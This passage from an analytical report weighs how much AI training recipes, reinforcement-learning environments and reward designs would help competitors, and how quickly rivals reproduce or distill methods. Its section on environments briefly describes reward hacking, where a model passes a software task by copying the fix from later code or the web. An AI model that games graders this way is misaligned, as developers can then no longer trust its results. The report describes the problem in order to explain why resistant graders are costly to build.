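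According to Luo and colleagues, developers of open-weight models generally withhold the pretraining data, the order in which it was used in training, and the complete state of the training run. The released files also contain no record of the designs that the developer tried and dropped. A competitor can usually copy an architecture from the final design, without seeing the experiments behind it.

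Luo and colleagues took the published configuration of Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and changed one thing, giving the model separate tables of numbers for reading tokens and for predicting them. Their model averages 57.8 across 15 tests, while Qwen3-1.7B averages 65.3. Because the architectures are almost the same, the gap must come mostly from the data, the amount of training and the rest of the recipe.

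By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues kept most of Olmo 2's architecture and hyperparameters for Olmo 3 but rebuilt the data. The 32-billion-parameter base model's average rose from 20.5 to 39.7 on programming tests and from 53.9 to 61.9 on mathematics, though its scores on multiple-choice science questions hardly changed. The team also doubled the length of text the model processes at once, so the new data may not account for all of the gains.

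These comparisons cover designs that are public. A closed developer could have a much better architecture, and a leak would reveal nearly all of it, since an architecture takes only a page or so to describe. The architecture would quickly lose its competitive value if anyone, including its owner, released an open-weight model that used it.

### Searching for hyperparameters

Developers look for good hyperparameters by trying a grid of values on small models. Luo and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to choose the peak learning rate and the length of its decay. They tried 25 combinations, pairing five peak values with five decay lengths that ranged from the last fifth of the run to the whole run.

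Many of the settings worked almost equally well. At the second-highest peak, for instance, decaying over 80% of the run and decaying over all of it gave losses (the measure of prediction error) only 0.0005 apart. A competitor that learned the exact value would gain almost nothing over one that chose a reasonable value nearby. Each combination was run only once, so differences that small could also be noise.

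The best settings changed with the length of the run, so small experiments become an unreliable guide to longer runs. At one peak learning rate, the shortest decay that came close to the best result took up 40% of the run when the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 60% when it trained on 50 or 100. The final model trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, well beyond the grid Luo and colleagues had tested, so they extrapolated from the trend and chose a long decay.

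Some apparent breakthroughs come from better settings. One group trained three versions of a model with 170 million parameters to compare two optimisers, the rules that turn errors into updates of the weights. The newer optimiser reached a loss of 3.029 and the older one 3.073. When the group adjusted the older one's learning rate so that its updates had the same size relative to the weights, it reached 3.030. Almost all of the newer optimiser's advantage came from the schedule it imposed, so a rival could have got nearly the same result by tuning the optimiser it already had.

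Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one. They doubled the learning rate for the larger model, which they call unintuitive, though doubling the batch size partly compensated for it. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, the comparison cost about $74,000. If they had known the best rate in advance, they could have skipped three of the four runs and saved about $55,000, or 2% of the $2.75 million for the whole model. A rival would save that much only if it had the same base model, because the best settings for these later stages differ between models.

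Token count and model size are more sensitive than the learning rate, because together they let a competitor estimate how much compute pretraining used.

### What a complete recipe lets others do

Fully open models are a direct test of what a rival could do with a complete training recipe. The most capable 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 performs close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size whose training data Alibaba has not published.

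| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 |

Olmo is ahead on seven of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report and behind on nine, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. They claim only to have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI goes further and says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks, but it treats the sixfold difference in tokens as an upper limit on the efficiency gain because the pipeline included distillation. Olmo's mid-training data includes worked reasoning from Google's Gemini and an earlier Qwen model, so other companies did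 some of the computing behind its performance. The cost estimate of $2.75 million also leaves out the earlier research and a further 21 days of RL on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000.

Other fully open developers have had mixed results. Apertus 70B averages 39.7 on the base-model mathematics tests, well below the smaller Olmo 3. K2-V2, also a 70-billion-parameter model, averages 72.9, ahead of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B (64.7) and Llama 3.1 70B (62.0). The fully open teams could read one another's recipes, yet their models differ a great deal. This suggests that a published recipe does not replace the judgement and effort of the people who use it, although some of the difference may reflect different priorities.

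The Tsinghua group set out to show how cheaply a small laboratory could train a useful model. It trained its best version of Puro-2B, released in August 2026, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using at most 96 RTX 5090 chips, which Nvidia sells for gaming computers. The computing for that run cost about $6,900. A shorter run costing $4,400 produced a model that outperformed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model from 2024.

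| Model | What the developer published | Average over 15 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, $4,400 run | Weights, data and code | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, $6,900 run | Weights, data and code | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Weights | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Weights | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Weights | 65.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Weights, data mixture and training settings | 65.9 |

The price covers a single run of the finished recipe, not data preparation, trial models, failed runs, evaluation or salaries. It also assumes $0.31 per chip-hour, which the group estimated from its own hardware and electricity costs because few companies rent out these chips. Based on peak performance, the group estimates that rented data-centre chips would cost about 2.7 times as much for the same work. SmolLM3, which has a different open recipe, performs better, but it is a larger model, and Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating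 its training would cost $719,000.

Puro-2B also shows how much the order of the data can matter. Luo and colleagues put the better-rated text later in training and averaged several late versions of the model, which raised its score by 1.8 points over the same data in random order. They estimate that getting the same score from randomly ordered data would have cost 2.4 times as much. The multiple is that large because the model had already read so much text that, with random ordering, doubling the tokens in the second phase of training added less than half a point. They admit that some test questions may have been in the later data, although the advantage survived further training.

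Neither project matched, or tried to match, the leading models of its time. Olmo 3 shows that an independent laboratory with a few million dollars can come close to a good open-weight model of the same size without access to that model's recipe. No one has published a complete recipe for a frontier model, so how much one would help a rival is unknown.

### Do secret data mixtures matter?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that AI companies have few important technical secrets. He points out that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. These developers keep some things secret, such as their data mixtures, but he doesn't think this matters much. xAI, which makes the Grok models, takes the opposite view in a lawsuit,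 calling its curated datasets valuable because they are not public.

Shlegeris and xAI are partly answering different questions. Shlegeris was estimating how much inside information would help someone trying to make AI go well, so a detail could be commercially valuable and still not matter for his estimate. His argument counts worse data as a disadvantage for open-weight developers, which implies that better data is worth having. He also concedes in a footnote that distillation probably makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than their methods are. xAI is talking about datasets, which include much more than the proportions of a mixture.

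The evidence on mixture proportions favours Shlegeris. Searching for good proportions takes little compute, researchers have published the method, and the careful mixtures that Chen and colleagues compared performed almost identically. Luo and colleagues used trial runs to set their proportions by hand, without searching for the best ones, and their model still outperformed Qwen2-1.5B.

xAI's claim is more plausible for the data itself. Olmo 3's gains over Olmo 2 came with new data and mostly unchanged settings, and Patel and Han's comparison of older and newer web text also points to data as the main source of progress in pretraining. But both cases concern public datasets, so they don't show that private data is much better than what a rival could assemble. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once on a leading company's private collection and once on the best public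 one. No company has published such a comparison.

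## How much do reinforcement-learning environments and reward designs give away?

Anyone can collect most of the text for pretraining, but most reinforcement-learning tasks have to be made. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to this later stage of training. By their account, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains came from what it did after pretraining. If they are right, a rival has more to learn from a developer's tasks and graders than from its web text. Companies also buy and sell these tasks, so the tasks have market prices.

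### One task from start to finish

One example that Barber and Denain give is fixing a software bug. The environment contains the program's code from before its programmers fixed the bug, along with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The prompt contains a description of the bug and an instruction to fix it. The model looks through the files, runs the program, changes a few lines and submits its patch. The grader then runs the program's tests, and the attempt succeeds if the tests that the bug had broken now pass and all the others still do.

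Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a published algorithm, compares a model's many attempts at a task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights. If only one attempt succeeded, its weight would be +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

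The developer repeats this over thousands of tasks. The loop is public knowledge, and most of the work goes into finding tasks of the right difficulty and graders that the model can't exploit.

### Difficulty and cheating

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. One founder of an environment company would accept such a task only if a person had solved it without help. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because it becomes able to solve the hardest ones as training proceeds. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might drop it.

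A task's difficulty depends on the model and on how many attempts a developer can run. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of at least one success, but eight attempts have only a 15% chance. A rival with a weaker model or fewer chips would find many of a leading company's tasks too hard, and one with a stronger model would find many too easy, so anyone who copied the collection would have to test and sort it again.

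Interviewees most often named resistance to cheating as the mark of a good environment. Developers call this cheating reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the work. In the software example, a model may find the fix in later versions of the code left in the copied repository, or on the web. The builder has to find and close these loopholes, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". Some companies also grade the process. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco start-up that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, checks whether the agent followed the rules as well as whether it got the right result.

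A bad task also wastes the computing power that the developer spends on it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates how much, assuming attempts of 500,000 tokens and a price of $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4. Each attempt then costs $7.50, a group of 64 costs $480, and a task that the developer uses five times costs $2,400. The estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits if buyers believe that cheap ones waste money. The attempt length was also a forecast. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that the company was seeing at the time, the total for the task falls from $2,400 to $480.

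A finished grader is worth more to a rival than a list of hyperparameters, which may not suit the rival's network. A grader that developers have revised for months to stop models from cheating works for anyone who has the file, so the rival benefits from those revisions without repeating the work.

Coding tasks are cheaper to reproduce because developers can automate much of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install and test each program. The project kept a change only if it fixed at least one failing test without breaking others, which left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. A second project, SWE-smith, makes more tasks by putting bugs into working code. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading developers combine the two approaches. If so, the procedure is publicly known,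 and the advantage comes from having private code to run it on. They believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups partly for their code repositories.

### What buyers pay

The prices Barber and Denain published in January 2026 are recollections from people in the business, but several interviewees independently gave similar ranges. Kourabi and Patel also give a price for the simplest website copies.

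| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A task with its grader | $200–2,000 for most | Barber and Denain |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A supply contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

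Reinforcement-learning environments are a small expense for companies the size of OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, for about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain put the company's projected spending on research computing in 2026 at around $19 billion.

Estimates of the total market vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expects that to grow three to five times into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million. The two figures may cover different things, since the $1 billion could include in-house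 work and other kinds of task.

Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which is the most direct evidence that companies pay for secrecy. If an environment costs $100,000 on shared terms, an exclusive buyer pays at least $300,000 more for the same software, and the extra money buys only the assurance that competitors won't have it.

The size of the premium for exclusivity is weaker evidence, because it also compensates the seller for lost customers. A vendor that expects to sell an environment to four or five laboratories at $100,000 each would want $400,000 to $500,000 to sell it to just one. The premium may therefore reflect the number of likely customers more than the harm a leak would do.

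The premium also applies only to buyers who choose exclusivity. Vendors sell many environments to several laboratories, so competitors train on the same files and have no secrets from one another about them. It is unclear how common this is. Kourabi and Patel say that most of the specialist companies keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts, usually to no more than three customers, while Barber and Denain describe both kinds of deal without saying which is more common. Kourabi and Patel also think that Anthropic, often the first customer of a new vendor, wants a large pool of suppliers so that competition lowers prices. If they are right, Anthropic probably does not expect a lasting advantage from the types of environment it hopes to make a commodity.

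### The market later in 2026

In July 2026, Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade tasks for AI developers, bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications and was already supplying several leading laboratories, so its work was not exclusive to one of them. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, argued that models can now learn almost any task that someone can define and score, and that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". His company had just bought an environment builder, so he had an obvious interest in making that argument.

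Stanciuc reports that another supplier, micro1, announced in October that it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier (CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026)).

None of this gives a new price for a task, and Mercor's growth reflects demand for experts as much as for software. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS about what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, puts Mercor's gross revenue in June at $2 billion a year and its payments to experts at more than $4 million a day. Those payments come to about $1.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of revenue. Foody claims that demand from the laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can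 supply. If experts are that scarce, even a rich rival can't quickly commission its own version of a large task collection, which makes the finished files more valuable.

Suppliers are also looking for customers among both American and Chinese developers. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge AI sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments contributed greatly to the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no direct evidence. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as clients. A Chinese developer that can buy good environments from an American supplier has less need to steal them, although it still couldn't buy those a competitor had commissioned exclusively.

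### The published algorithm and the details that make it work

The rules that turn scores into updates take much less space than an environment, and researchers have published the main algorithms. The remaining secrets are adjustments that make those algorithms work on long problems. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how much these adjustments can matter.

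*DAPO* describes training Qwen2.5-32B, a public pretrained model, on mathematics problems with plain GRPO. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same pretrained model with its own version of RL. Other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and *DAPO* concludes that DeepSeek's report may have left out critical details. It makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's post on o1. The researchers then added five changes to their training method, one after another.

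| Change, added to those above it | How it works | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | The starting point | 30 |
| Ignore answers that reach the length limit | The model no longer learns from an answer that ran out of space | 36 |
| Raise the upper limit on updates | Unlikely tokens can become more likely faster, so the model keeps trying varied approaches | 38 |
| Penalise length gradually | A small penalty grows as the answer approaches the limit | 41 |
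| Give every token equal weight | A long answer counts in proportion to its length | 42 |
| Replace uninformative problems | The model skips problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed | 50 |

A small change to the upper limit on probability increases was decisive. The usual setting stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% per update, so a token with a 1% probability gets little encouragement beyond 1.2%. The researchers raised this limit to 28% and left the limit on decreases at 20%. Without the change, the model's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, which left little to compare.

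The length penalty is almost as simple. It starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to a full point at 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, earns 0.5.

These changes raised the score by 20 points, past DeepSeek's, in half as many training steps. How much each one contributed is less certain, because the individual gains depend on the order in which the researchers added them. The researchers averaged 32 runs, but the test has only 30 questions, so the one-point gain from equal token weights amounts to a third of a question. They trained only on mathematics, and these experiments did not test their claim that the method transfers readily to other tasks.

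An engineer could memorise all five changes in a few minutes. While they were secret, they would have been very useful to any competitor whose plain version had stalled at 30. But a capable team could find them without much difficulty, since the ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers published theirs less than two months after DeepSeek's report. They also released the code and the 17,000 training problems, which they had rewritten so that every answer was a whole number and could be graded reliably. For example, if the original answer was a complicated fraction, the new question asked for the sum of the numbers in it.

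Developers published more in 2026. Outsiders can reuse the RL framework, environments and graders that Xiaomi has released, but they can't repeat the whole training without the pretraining data. Competitors can also try the partial-credit rule of Mehta and colleagues and the all-or-nothing rule in *Maco-RL* on their own tasks, since both are public.

DeepSeek has disclosed less about its tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that it trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. This indicates the scale of the effort, but not which tasks DeepSeek used or how it filtered them. At Barber and Denain's prices, that many tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026.

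### How quickly tasks go stale

A model that has mastered a task learns nothing more from it. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the pseudonymous blogger andersonbcdefg argues that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have the skill it teaches, because they can then produce unlimited cheap examples themselves. The post compares environment builders with the low-paid workers who wrote training conversations until models could do it better. It also points out that free environments, such as those on Prime Intellect's hub, mean paid ones have to be much better.

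Some tasks are out of date before anyone trains on them. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a University of Leicester mathematician who writes problems for Surge AI, constructs problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT within half an hour. This is one anecdote, from a field where models have improved especially fast, so tasks in medicine or accounting may last longer.

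The software around a task keeps its value longer than the task itself. Barber and Denain say that a single simulated application can support hundreds of tasks, so a developer can write harder ones when the old ones become too easy. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy a copied website once, reuse it for later models, and feed the records of earlier attempts back into mid-training. A leaked simulated copy of Slack might therefore be useful for years, but the tasks inside it for only a few months.

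Tasks also stop being useful at different times for different companies. A problem that a leading developer has retired because its model passes 70% of the time may be the right difficulty for a competitor a year behind. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories are often more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in RL, because RL is hard to run at large scale. Records of successful attempts could be worth more to these laboratories than the environment itself. But they can get similar records through distillation, so a leak would mostly save them time and expense.

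### Are environments the most sensitive part of the recipe?

There is a fairly strong case that reinforcement-learning environments and reward designs are the most sensitive part of a training recipe. Nobody can read them from a model's published weights, a copied environment works immediately, and good ones take scarce experts and many rounds of checking to build. Architectures and data mixtures have at most one or two of these properties. Private user data may be just as hard to replace, but it is much less likely to appear in a description of how a company trains its models.

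The value of a stolen set is still limited. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a sceptical post on whether better environments will speed up AI progress, argues that extra effort on environments will probably come from other projects that are nearly as productive. If so, developers have already balanced environments against other uses of their money, and a modest batch of a competitor's tasks would be worth roughly what it cost to make. The post also says that companies may have had little benefit so far from good environments, in which case a large, high-quality collection could be worth much more than its price. Foody's claim that environments are now the main constraint also suggests a higher value.

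A leak could also harm the owner directly. If the tasks and solutions reached the public web, they could end up in the owner's next pretraining data, and the model might then solve the tasks from memory. The owner would have to find and remove the copies or replace the tasks. Learning rates and architectures don't have this problem, because they work just as well after others know them.

### The list of task types

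Keeping the broad subjects secret matters much less. Barber and Denain's interviewees openly described a shift from mathematics towards coding and office work, with growing demand for tasks that take many steps. Vendors advertise the jobs they simulate. Kourabi and Patel even describe what individual laboratories buy. They think Anthropic has concentrated on code and is expanding into computer use and biology, and that Google's teams want environments for coding, computer use and machine-learning research. Some of this is guesswork, but competitors can already get a reasonable picture from it.

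Companies do protect information about what they want from vendors, sometimes by building environments in-house. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes buyers that keep their own environments and ask outside vendors only for data that fits a specification. After Meta's deal with Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of training data, several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale. Kourabi and Patel say the laboratories did not want Meta to have access to the data they wanted most. The laboratories were probably concerned about both the files and the requests, but either would have shown Meta where its competitors thought their models were weak.

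The sensitivity of a list therefore depends on how detailed and recent it is. A developer could tell an inspector that it trains a model on coding, spreadsheets and customer support without revealing much that competitors couldn't learn from its suppliers' websites. Competitors would gain more from the number of tasks in each field for a model still in training, because they could learn months before release which products the company was preparing to improve.

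## How quickly do rivals reproduce a method they have not been shown?

A company can lose its lead in a method without any leak. Sometimes several developers find the same method because they are running similar experiments. Sometimes a developer releases a product that works, and its competitors reconstruct the method behind it. Competitors can also train their own models on the product's outputs without reconstructing the method. The faster rivals can do any of this, the shorter the lead and the less the secret can be worth.

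### Independent discovery

In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more training text. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In 2020 OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would train a network of about 51 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. A developer that didn't know the rule was making its networks too large and training them on too little text.

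People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws before DeepMind published them, according to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. If so, the three companies gained nothing by hiding the laws from one another. Shlegeris doesn't say when or how the other two companies learned them. They may have found the laws independently, since OpenAI had published an earlier set in 2020 that any company with enough chips could improve on. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so those two may have had a common source. Shlegeris also thinks few other facts have been common knowledge inside the leading companies and unknown outside them.

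Developers have since moved away from the rule. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that recent models train on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla laws recommend. One likely reason is that smaller models cost less to run for customers.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known method that competitors have reconstructed is the one behind OpenAI's reasoning models. In November 2023, the press reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which outsiders later took to be the origin of o1, the company's first reasoning model.

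| Date | Event | Months since the reports about Q* |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reports about Q* appear | 0 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 10 |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 as an open-weight model | 14 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason at length | 15 |

The lead time depends on where the count begins. A 2026 LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months, based on R1 matching several benchmark scores that o1-preview was first to reach. OpenAI's lead was 14 months if counted from the reports about Q*.

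Even the shorter figure may overstate how long competitors took to understand the method. An Epoch AI researcher has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds it believable. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before its own release on work other than figuring out the method, such as training and testing a product.

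Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about this kind of training. He also thinks such long periods of secrecy have become harder to sustain. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and he doubts that it could now hold back a leading model for so long. He expects long periods of secrecy to return if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best model quickly.

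A release helps competitors because they learn from it which approaches can work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after one showed it was possible. Suppose a developer has ten promising ideas, each of which costs $10 million to test, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average, costing $55 million, to find the one that works. If a competitor's product has already shown which idea works, the developer can spend $10 million on that one.

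R1 was only partly a reconstruction, though. DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm, an important part of R1's method, in early 2024, months before o1 came out. The success of o1 then gave DeepSeek a reason to invest more in the method.

DeepSeek also seems to have used less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and makes what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. If either assumption is wrong, the tenfold difference could be much larger or smaller.

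According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on computing for the RL stage, the new part of R1's training, compared with $5.576 million for the base model. These figures come mostly from DeepSeek, later analyses have questioned them, and the base model figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Still, they suggest that a competitor with a good base model could add reasoning for about a twentieth of what the base model had cost, if it knew how.

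R1 matched o1 on published math and science tests, but customers pay for more than test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably too sweeping. They contrast R1 with two Chinese models from summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. By that standard, competitors took much longer than four months to catch up.

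### An academic team and AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a test of how far an outline of a method can take a competitor. DeepMind's system, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, won a prediction contest in late 2020. Outsiders knew that it made its predictions directly from sets of related protein sequences, using attention and a component designed to handle rotations in space. DeepMind had not yet published the exact architecture, the training objective or the techniques that made training work.

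According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, using only this information. The team published it seven months later, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind published its full method. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match the real ones, where 100 is a perfect match, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Epoch AI read these scores from a chart.

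The academic team thus got most of the performance without the details, but its system was about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2. Less computing power could explain part of that gap, since RoseTTAFold, trained on 64 chips for four weeks, used roughly half as much compute. Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 was also more efficient. If that is right, the unpublished details still gave some advantage after capable competitors had worked for seven months.

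### How far open-weight models trail

Two cases can't establish a typical lead time. The nearest thing to an average is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated this lag at three months for the period up to October 2025, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It later estimated a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

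To calculate the later figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. If its actual score must be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

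Others have since measured the gap with different tests. *how far behind are open models* separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions developers should not be able to train on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks. The newest figure, from December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

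| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, released April 2026 | About 8 months |
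| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The shorter estimates are probably too low. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI estimated eight months using tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune more heavily to public tests. But private tests can overstate the lag, because evaluators often protect the questions by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

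Raschka's 93-day lag also looks short given the difference in scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Both figures can be right, because the lag measures the time since the leading models were last at the open model's level. If the leaders have just jumped ahead, the lag won't reflect that jump until an open model matches it.

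Even an exact figure for the lag between rivals would be a poor measure of how fast recipes spread. Distillation shortens the lag without spreading the method. A shortage of chips lengthens it, because a developer with a tenth of the compute may understand a method but be unable to use it at full scale. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai allegedly postponed releases after losing access to advanced chips.

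The count also starts on the day a model is released, so it leaves out the time its developer spent using the method privately, which was at least ten months for o1. It includes only open-weight developers, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete most closely with one another.

### Training on a competitor's outputs

Distillation often needs little data. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had made by training existing open-weight networks on about 800,000 of R1's worked answers. Epoch AI estimates that these answers total 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on three tests.

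| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

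How much of R1's ability survived distillation depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model lost fewer than 5 points on MATH and more than 20 on the other two, so judging distillation by the easier mathematics test would greatly overestimate it. OpenAI's "mini" models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI reports that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

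In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on outputs from its Claude models. According to Taboga's summary, the allegations involve more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Moonshot later reported its Kimi K3 model's best results in those same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and no court has ruled on the accusations.

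MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, they would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small models. The analyst Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks this would be enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

The dispute has since become political. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation less than a week after Moonshot released K3 in July, and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Because it is unclear whether copyright law covers a model's weights, developers mostly complain that distillation breaks their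 terms of service.

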